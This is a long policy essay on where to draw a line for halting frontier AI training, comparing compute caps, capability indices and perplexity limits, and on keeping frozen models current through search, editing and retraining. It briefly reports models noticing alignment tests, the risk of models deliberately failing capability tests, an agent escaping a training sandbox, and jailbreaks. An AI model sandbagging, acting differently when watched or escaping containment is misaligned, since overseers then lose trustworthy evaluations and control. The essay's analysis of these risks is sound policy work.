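Governments could keep the permitted level of ability constant for a while by dividing the cap by r each year. If r is 3, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. If r is 10, it would take two. MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22, so lowering the cap further would require inspectors to monitor machines that the draft now exempts. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if progress went far enough, for instance if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

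Restricting research would have to work very well. Scher and colleagues think that the halt might need to last for decades. For a cap of 10^24 to stay below GPT-6 Astra's level for 20 years, methods could improve by no more than

1000^(1/20) ≈ 1.41

times a year, which is slower than even the low end of the 2024 estimate.

Verification would also be harder than for data centres. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But states that refuse inspections of their military data centres would be very unlikely to allow inspections of their classified research, and a state with no secret programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none.

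A line that leaves existing AI in use has a further problem: if existing models can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers achieve much less. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports an early sign of this from the team behind OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8%. This is a small measurement, and it covers only programming, which is one part of research, but it suggests that the permitted use of existing AI could help to undermine the restrictions on new training.

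A ban on larger training runs affects a few companies and their buildings. Adding a ban on some kinds of research would also restrict what people may study and publish, giving universities and civil liberties groups reason to oppose it even if they have no interest in training frontier models.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Since late 2024, much of developers' progress has come from reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in the *Rosetta Stone* data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also find that the yearly gain in ability roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 units to 0.69. This change of pace is only suggestive, because it came some months before reasoning models appeared and because their method raised a false alarm 38% of the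 time in simulations.

Comparing reasoning models with conventional ones gives better evidence. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as conventional models would with about ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI describes this improvement as being as large as the Transformer's, at least on some tests. However, a model that reasons for longer uses more compute for each answer.

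A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have examined the weaker one first. Similarly, Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Developers are still scaling up, though. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction.

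A rule that adds up all training compute includes reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally, regardless of how much ability each adds. It also leaves out inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. That omission was reasonable when training largely determined a model's ability, but it no longer does. Running a model is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

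This may matter less to a treaty than it appears. Barnett notes that if a model needed a great deal of inference to become dangerous, it might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. That would hold only until the model could run on a cluster too small for them to be watching. Governments could also monitor inference directly, and Ansari finds that commercial technology exists for 15 of the 20 mechanisms that might help. However, none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state running its own models. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy and mean policing the use of existing AI.

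### Compute as a first filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, concludes that compute works best as a first filter, with other evidence used to decide what to do about the models it picks out. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for screening models but can't govern what happens after training.

Errors in a compute threshold do less harm when it is used as a filter than when it is used as a ban. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, whereas a ban would have stopped the developer from training the model at all. Both miss a dangerous model below the threshold, but a regulator using a filter can add that model to the list later, as the European Commission is allowed to do. Under a ban based on compute alone, the model would be legal, and by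 the time anyone tested it, there might be copies that nobody could recall.

MIRI's cap is about a thousand times lower than the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, which leaves a margin for error. By the estimates above, that margin would last about three years if methods improve tenfold a year and about six if they improve threefold. Governments could use that time, but they would have to test what the permitted models can do to know how much of it was left.

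## What capability tests show about ability as the line

People who want to limit frontier training fear what a model might do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold would apply to that ability directly, however much compute went into the model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore miss some of the world's best models.

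Nobody can test a model until the developer has paid for at least part of its training. Developers can test unfinished versions and stop if the scores look worrying, but post-training may add a good deal of ability afterwards. A capability line therefore can't be used to refuse a project before anyone has spent money on it, as the oil line can.

Someone also has to decide what level of ability crosses the line. Developers and researchers have tried to do this by naming particular dangerous abilities, combining many tests into one score, and measuring how well a model predicts text.

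### Dangerous abilities

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two success rates, often called uplift, estimates how much the model helps. Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 30 of another 100 with it. The uplift is ten percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about twelve, so the model may not have helped at all. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin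 would shrink to about four points, but that would be a very large trial to run before every release.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) shows how one company handled this uncertainty. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Testers, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, spent 5,000 hours trying to get harmful results from GPT-5. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version met the threshold, but it treated that version as High and released it with extra safeguards such as automatic monitors.

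That was a sensible precaution and a fairly easy one to take, because crossing the threshold only required OpenAI to add safeguards. If "High" had meant a ban, the company would have had to abandon its main new product on evidence it considered inconclusive. A treaty that used these thresholds would have to specify who bears the burden of proof and have someone other than the developer run the tests.

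### One score from many tests

A general index avoids having to list every danger in advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the *Rosetta Stone* scale, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The standard formula for the expected score S, as a fraction of full marks, is

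S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores on record. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as enough of their tests overlap.

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 5, the formula predicts 18% for GPT-4.5 (C = 2.09) and 78% for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). If the difficulty were 0, both would score above 99.9%, so the test could not separate them.

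Only the difference between C and D affects the prediction, so adding ten to the score of every model and every test would not change it. The zero point and the size of a unit are both conventions. A score of 180 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular danger, and a government that chose it as a limit would need some other reason to think models become unsafe at that score.

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the public index, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched that record. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That range spans about seven points, or roughly four months of progress at the past year's pace. If the legal limit had been 155, a regulator could not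 have told whether Gemini 3 Pro was over it.

The score also depends on who calculates it. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with a different mix of tests. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that this version gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and an unreleased Anthropic model 186.3. Fable 5.2, which is public, scores more than five points higher when Anthropic, its developer, does the scoring. This need not be dishonest, but a legal limit would have to specify the tests, the settings and who runs them.

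### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a measure that needs no exam questions. During pre-training a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of T tokens, with p the probability the model gave to each correct token,

H = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

perplexity = e^H

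H is the loss from the scaling laws, also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains why some researchers consider it more than a score for guessing words. A token that the model gave probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, and to do so it must learn regularities in the data.

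Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/128. Then

H = (ln 128) / 4 ≈ 1.21

perplexity = e^1.21 ≈ 3.4

On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens.

Suppose another developer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the same text into seven pieces. If that developer's model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/128, its perplexity is 128^(1/7), or 2. The second model looks much better although it predicted the text no better than the first. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a shared limit on perplexity per token would appear to bring Anthropic's models closer to the bar. Measuring perplexity per character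 instead of per token removes most of this problem.

The test text matters too, since a model trained on more code will do better on code. Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that OpenAI measured its models on code it had kept out of their training. That code came from OpenAI's own software, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Anthropic likewise used its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A neutral examiner could test models on a secret text and measure the results per character, but every developer would have to give that examiner access to its unreleased models.

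### OpenAI's case for limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models and asked competitors to accept common limits. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. If so, perplexity tracks the source of new abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for. Using perplexity also partly answers the objection that tests come too late, because developers can forecast log-perplexity before a training run, watch it fall and stop at an agreed value.

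The published figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for an unnamed model, as Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a model at 0.76 would need

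(0.76 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.4 years

to reach the top of Pachocki's range, or about five months. At the older rate it would need almost three years. The newer trend covers less than a year and the amount of test code was small, so the five months are only a rough indication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

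Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea a company position on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to keep people in charge. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

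Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because by Constantin's account their company paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. But the proposal can't yet work as a line without a number, and a limit designed to rise would not keep the world at today's level of AI for long.

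### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The most serious problem is that pre-training loss does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The figures below, from oaoage's account of the reply, compare four OpenAI models by loss and score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

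| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart supports the same objection over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

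Developers could also manipulate the measure. They would want to make their models look bad at prediction, which is easier than making a weak model look good. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, however capable it was. Kaplan has in mind subtler methods that would cost almost nothing, such as changing how developers train a model or format the test.

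Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pre-training would make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments, or sets of practice tasks, for this training. The company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much a limit based on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov took 19 openly published reasoning models and modelled each one's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its log-perplexity, adjusted for tokenizers. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models, so a limit would remove at most about half of the progress. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading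 closed models. The result might also change under a real limit, once companies put all their effort into the methods that remained legal.

The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture later training and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions measure the danger more directly, but a developer can measure them only once the model exists, which is the problem perplexity was meant to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

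Neither company has shown which abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted this for the models on OpenAI's chart. Yudkowsky seems to be right, and the lack of such predictions weakens the case for any numerical limit on perplexity much more than the tokenizer problem does, since that problem has a technical fix.

### Why a low score may not mean a safe model

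OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes systems that beat the smartest people in some intellectual contests but still have serious weaknesses. A combined index averages these strengths and weaknesses, but a single strength may make a model dangerous. Two models could both score 170 when only one could help a novice grow a pathogen. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and warn that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them overall.

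Tests also become less useful as models approach the top score. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results. This is a more serious problem for regulators than for people who rank models. As long as a model fails a test of dangerous skills, the developer has evidence that it is below the line. Once it passes, the developer needs a harder test to measure its abilities, and until somebody writes one, nobody can show that the next model is safe either.

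A model may also notice that somebody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

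The 96% figure does not show that the model hid any ability, because alignment evaluations measure behaviour and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. The figure is still troubling for a capability line, because a model that knew a high score would lead to restrictions could deliberately do badly. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as perplexity falls, so the tests would become less reliable just as governments came to depend on them more.

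### Models that may already be over the line

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

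This supports leaving those models in use. It is also a good argument for some kind of capability line, since the models' safety came mainly from their limited ability. But METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. It also judged only the danger from the models' own behaviour, not what people might do with them, and only as of July, before Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out.

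In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* expresses more concern about the model's general ability and estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

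On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards may have made the hacking ability acceptable, in which case ability alone is the wrong line. Or the April restriction may have been right and commercial pressure shortened it, in which case governments should have drawn a line below Mythos Preview. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is correct, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a reason not to assume that the safeguards were enough.

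If the second reading is correct, a capability line would restrict both new training and the use of existing AI, just as the carbon budget requires some existing oil fields to close early. A compute threshold can exempt old models without contradiction, because nobody believes that a number of operations is dangerous in itself. But a rule that treated a certain level of hacking ability as too dangerous for public use could not sensibly exempt existing models that have it.

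They could do this for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran on computers it controlled, but not for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A strict capability line would therefore bind only companies that keep their weights private.

Unreleased models also make the line harder to draw. The unreleased Anthropic model that scored 186.3 is almost seven points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the same scale. If a limit exempted every model that had finished training, Anthropic could release this one, and the public would have more capable AI after the limit than before it. If the limit were instead set at the level of the best public model, Anthropic could not release it, even though the company had already paid for the training.

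OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI at around "today's capability levels" should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, and that superintelligence might need something different. This is close to a line between existing AI and new frontier training, but the best models have since gained about 20 points on the Epoch index. Many models now in use would exceed a limit fixed at November 2025 levels, and a limit that moved with the current date would not restrict anything. A government that wanted to protect everything in public use in December 2026 would have to set its limit no lower than Fable 5.2. It would then be accepting a level of hacking ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release eight months earlier, and relying on Anthropic's safeguards to contain it.

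## What updating experiments show about keeping existing models useful

If governments stopped frontier training and exempted existing models, people would have to rely on those models for years, perhaps decades. Customers might not accept that, and for technical reasons the models might not keep working at all.

A model's weights don't wear out. A copy will give the same answers in 2036 as in 2026, as long as somebody keeps hardware that can run it. But facts change, programmers rewrite the software that models work with, and attackers find new ways around safeguards. An old model falls behind only on questions whose answers have changed or are new, so it will still explain Pythagoras's theorem as well as it ever did.

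### How fast knowledge ages

A model's training cut-off is the date of the latest text in its training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured how accuracy changes around that date, using 31,510 questions that language models wrote from daily news published between 2020 and 2024. Each question is worded as if the event were still to come. If the event came before a model's cut-off, the model can draw the answer from its training data, but otherwise it has to forecast. Over the five years, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice.

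The true-or-false scores fell by about 5% a year, averaged over eight models. The similarity to the decline rate of an old oil field means little, because guessing gets half of such questions right, which gives accuracy a floor that oil output lacks. Two of the models also did especially badly because they often refused to answer.

Those models are now old, but other studies have found much the same pattern. *TiEBe* (2025) reports that models recalled world events from 2015 to 2022 about equally well, but did notably worse on events from 2023 to 2025, when their training data ran out. In medicine the decline starts earlier. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) finds that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as guidelines get more recent, with no sharp drop at the cut-off. This is probably because the training data contains far more text about old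 guidelines than new ones. If so, a model frozen today is already out of date on part of what happened before its cut-off. Better models may not go out of date more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites earlier work in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on questions about the future.

Users can't easily tell which of a model's answers are outdated. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six small open models and found that they gave outdated answers as confidently as correct ones. Standard measures of a model's uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at detecting outdated facts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained to identify outdated facts from the model's internal activity scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

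### Looking up current documents

The simplest remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights stay the same, so retrieval would remain available even if governments banned all training.

Web search works well for simple facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions of an OpenAI model, got 23.3% of open questions right without searching. With web search, it got 93.5% of the questions it attempted right. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used harder questions, which required models to combine several articles about news from after their training cut-offs. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model,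 the search software and how much searching was allowed.

Models sometimes search and still give the old answer. In August 2026, five months after Enrique Lores took over as chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the results, and confirmed that Alex Chriss held the job. In a comparison of several models, Walters and colleagues found that 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had read only the search snippets, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it.

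Putting the right page directly into the prompt fixed most of these errors, but the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed an outdated claim about a footballer in 8 of 49 cases, down from 16. Walters and colleagues examined the model's layers and found that in these failures the new club initially ranked above the old one, but the order reversed in the last few layers.

These tests cover gaps of months. After ten years, a news article might assume so much unfamiliar background that an old model would misread it. Dai and colleagues found a hint of this even when they gave models the article containing the answer. Accuracy was around 90%, but in most models it gradually fell for later articles.

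Software is a harder test, because the model has to use new information and not just repeat it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a short description of a recent change to a Python library and asked for a program that used it. Among the programs in which the model tried to follow the change, 42.6% ran, compared with 66.4% when the models had the full documentation.

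*RustEvo^2* (2025) did a similar test with the programming language Rust:

| | Changes before the cut-off | Changes after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Without documentation | 56.1% correct | 32.5% correct |
| With documentation | 70.9% correct | 41.4% correct |

Documentation helped in both cases, but it helped more with changes the models could have seen in training, so the gap between the two cases grew. Most of the models in these two studies were small or are now old. A current coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it would probably do much better. But if libraries changed for ten years while the model stayed the same, it would have to look up more and more of what it can now recall from training.

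### Editing single facts

Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. It needs very little compute, but the best-known methods fail at any realistic scale. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of updating models on 506,035 questions and answers drawn from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Three standard editing methods broke the model within a few hundred edits, or a few hours' worth of those changes. Retrieval did best, but it took up to twice as long to answer, and its task was easy because the researchers had stored the questions with their answers. Light fine-tuning also beat editing when the researchers averaged the new weights with the old ones.

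Some of the damage from editing is easy to miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to each of several models. The edits all succeeded, but three of the five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on the MMLU exam. Other edited models kept their exam scores but became worse at judging which documents to believe. In a test with deliberately conflicting documents, accuracy fell from 59% to between 45% and 47%. An owner who combined editing with retrieval could therefore get worse results than with retrieval alone.

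Newer editing methods keep working through more edits. *HoReN* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory and still worked well after 50,000 edits, whereas a leading earlier method collapsed between 2,000 and 5,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports a method that held up through 500,000 edits. However, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested declined in the long run. Retrieval is already a practical way to maintain existing models, and editing may become one.

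### Training on newer text

The most thorough remedy is continued pre-training, in which developers resume the first stage of training with recent text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it 113 times with successive snapshots of the web up to July 2024. Each update used only text that existed by the date of its snapshot.

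Models trained only on new text forgot much of the old. The best recipe for general web text therefore gave half of each update to older pages, and made smaller and smaller changes to the weights over the years. Li and colleagues found that this took 440 billion tokens, 2.6 times fewer than the 1.16 trillion used to retrain from scratch about every two years. The updated model predicted web text from the whole period about as well as the retrained model, and scored 49.3 on general tests, against 50.6.

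No updating method worked best on every subject. Replaying old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a long-established Python library, but hurt with PyTorch, which appeared only in 2016. The tests that tracked time measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether it answered questions correctly. The experiments are good evidence that a small model can stay useful through a decade of updates, but much weaker evidence about a frontier model, whose abilities depend heavily on post-training that Li and colleagues did not include.

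Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six published models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with web pages from after their training cut-offs. Five of the six got better at answering questions about later news, but the average gain was only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on 6 billion carefully chosen tokens worked about as well as training on 40 billion mixed ones. But the models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained. Those that had already trained on the most text for their size tended to learn the least, so heavily trained frontier models might be hard to update.

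Better-organized data can give much larger gains. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in order, and the model's accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. The web isn't organized as dated records, so someone would have to prepare them.

### How far 10^23 FLOP would go

MIRI's draft treaty would let developers post-train existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP, and it counts continued pre-training towards that limit. The limit allows about 167 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, using the formula C ≈ 6ND. Whether that is enough to keep the model current depends on if larger models need more text, and the table shows both cases.

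| Experiment | Tokens used | Share of the limit if a larger model needs the same amount | Share of the limit if the need grows with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öncel and colleagues, 7-billion model | 6 billion | 4% | 51% |
| Öncel and colleagues, 1-billion model | 6 billion | 4% | 360% |
| Li and colleagues, 3-billion model, twelve updates | 35 billion | 21% | 700% |

The first possibility seems more likely for facts. The number of facts that change, such as who runs a company, does not depend on the size of the model, and Öncel and colleagues used the same 6 billion tokens for models of very different sizes. Those tokens came from about 16 months of web pages, so ten years would take about 45 billion, which is under the limit even if a treaty counted all the updates together. But none of these continued pre-training experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so this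 conclusion extrapolates at least tenfold in model size. The limit would also allow only 17 billion tokens for a model with a trillion active parameters.

Repeating a model's post-training could take more compute than training it on the new text. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the model as it was before post-training, which means the developer has to post-train it again. This took little compute for their models, but it might take more than 10^23 FLOP for a frontier model that owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning. In that case, the developer would have to update the finished model directly, as *Specialists Learn Faster* did with Gemma, and hope that it kept its skills.

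### Repairing unsafe behaviour

Existing models also need updates to stay safe. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. When someone finds a new one, the developer can retrain the model to resist it or block such requests with a filter, but the filter is often a smaller model that needs training too. If a treaty banned all training, attackers could keep looking for jailbreaks while developers lost one of their main ways to fix them, and existing AI would become less safe to use.

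The repairs need little compute. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of MIRI's limit. Reinforcement learning would take more compute because the model has to generate many attempts, but there is plenty of room for it under the limit. The repair would still not reach people who had downloaded the old weights and saw no reason to replace them.

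Updating a model's knowledge could also undo earlier safety training. Öncel and colleagues found that, in the models that learned the most, 9% to 16% of previously correct true-or-false answers about older news became wrong. They did not test whether the models still refused dangerous requests, but a developer would have to check this after every update.

### When upkeep becomes improvement

A treaty therefore has to allow some training, and developers could use the same allowance to make models more capable. They could use 10^23 FLOP to train a model on last year's news or to run reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. MIRI lists the effect of post-training on ability among the things that are not well understood. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how models now gain abilities during pre-training, post-training and use, so the idea of a finished model is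 becoming less clear.

Inspectors could not always tell from the data whether a training run was meant to update a model or make it more capable. Öncel and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the same text at nine learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. The model recalled news best at a learning rate of 0.00003. At ten times that rate, recall got much worse while scores on general tests kept rising. Both runs used the same data and compute, so an inspector who checked only those would have missed the difference. The experiment covered only this one small model, and the changes in its general scores were small.

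Governments could instead test each model before and after an update, and reject the update if general ability had risen too far. This looks feasible for updates that keep a model's facts current, because all six of Öncel's updated models stayed within 0.01 of their original average on 13 general tests. Governments would have to compare each updated model with the original, not with the previous version, because ten updates that each added 0.01 would add 0.1 in total. This approach would also depend on tests that a model could deliberately fail.

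A lower ceiling would be easier to enforce. At 10^22 FLOP, the 100-billion-parameter model could train on 17 billion tokens, almost three times what Öncel and colleagues used, and developers would have a tenth as much compute to make it more capable. But if larger models need much more text to stay current, their owners would have to rely mostly on search under that ceiling.

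## What usage and company accounts show about the need for newer models

Web search and modest retraining could probably keep the facts in today's models current for years. It is less certain that people and firms would accept models that never got much better, or that the companies running those models could stay in business. Nobody has a figure for how much AI ability the world needs, so the evidence has to come from what people use and pay for.

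### Adoption lags behind ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly the models improve. One precedent they cite is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they swapped a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around electric power. If AI follows the same course, firms could keep finding new uses for today's models long after training stopped. They would probably not welcome this use of their argument, because they oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI out of people's hands and would rather make society more resilient to it.

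Spending by large companies fits their account. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Yet those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Some of them also buy from its rivals, but with spending this low, they have probably not reorganised around the technology.

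The savings have also disappointed some buyers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after firms invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". But only 40% of the companies reported cost savings below 10%, so many of the others may have saved more.

Firms may be using good models badly, in which case they need time rather than new models. Or the models may still fail at the work that costs firms most. Anthropic's economic research suggests that the models are at least part of the problem. Claude succeeds at most of the tasks people give it, but its success rate falls the longer the task would take a person.

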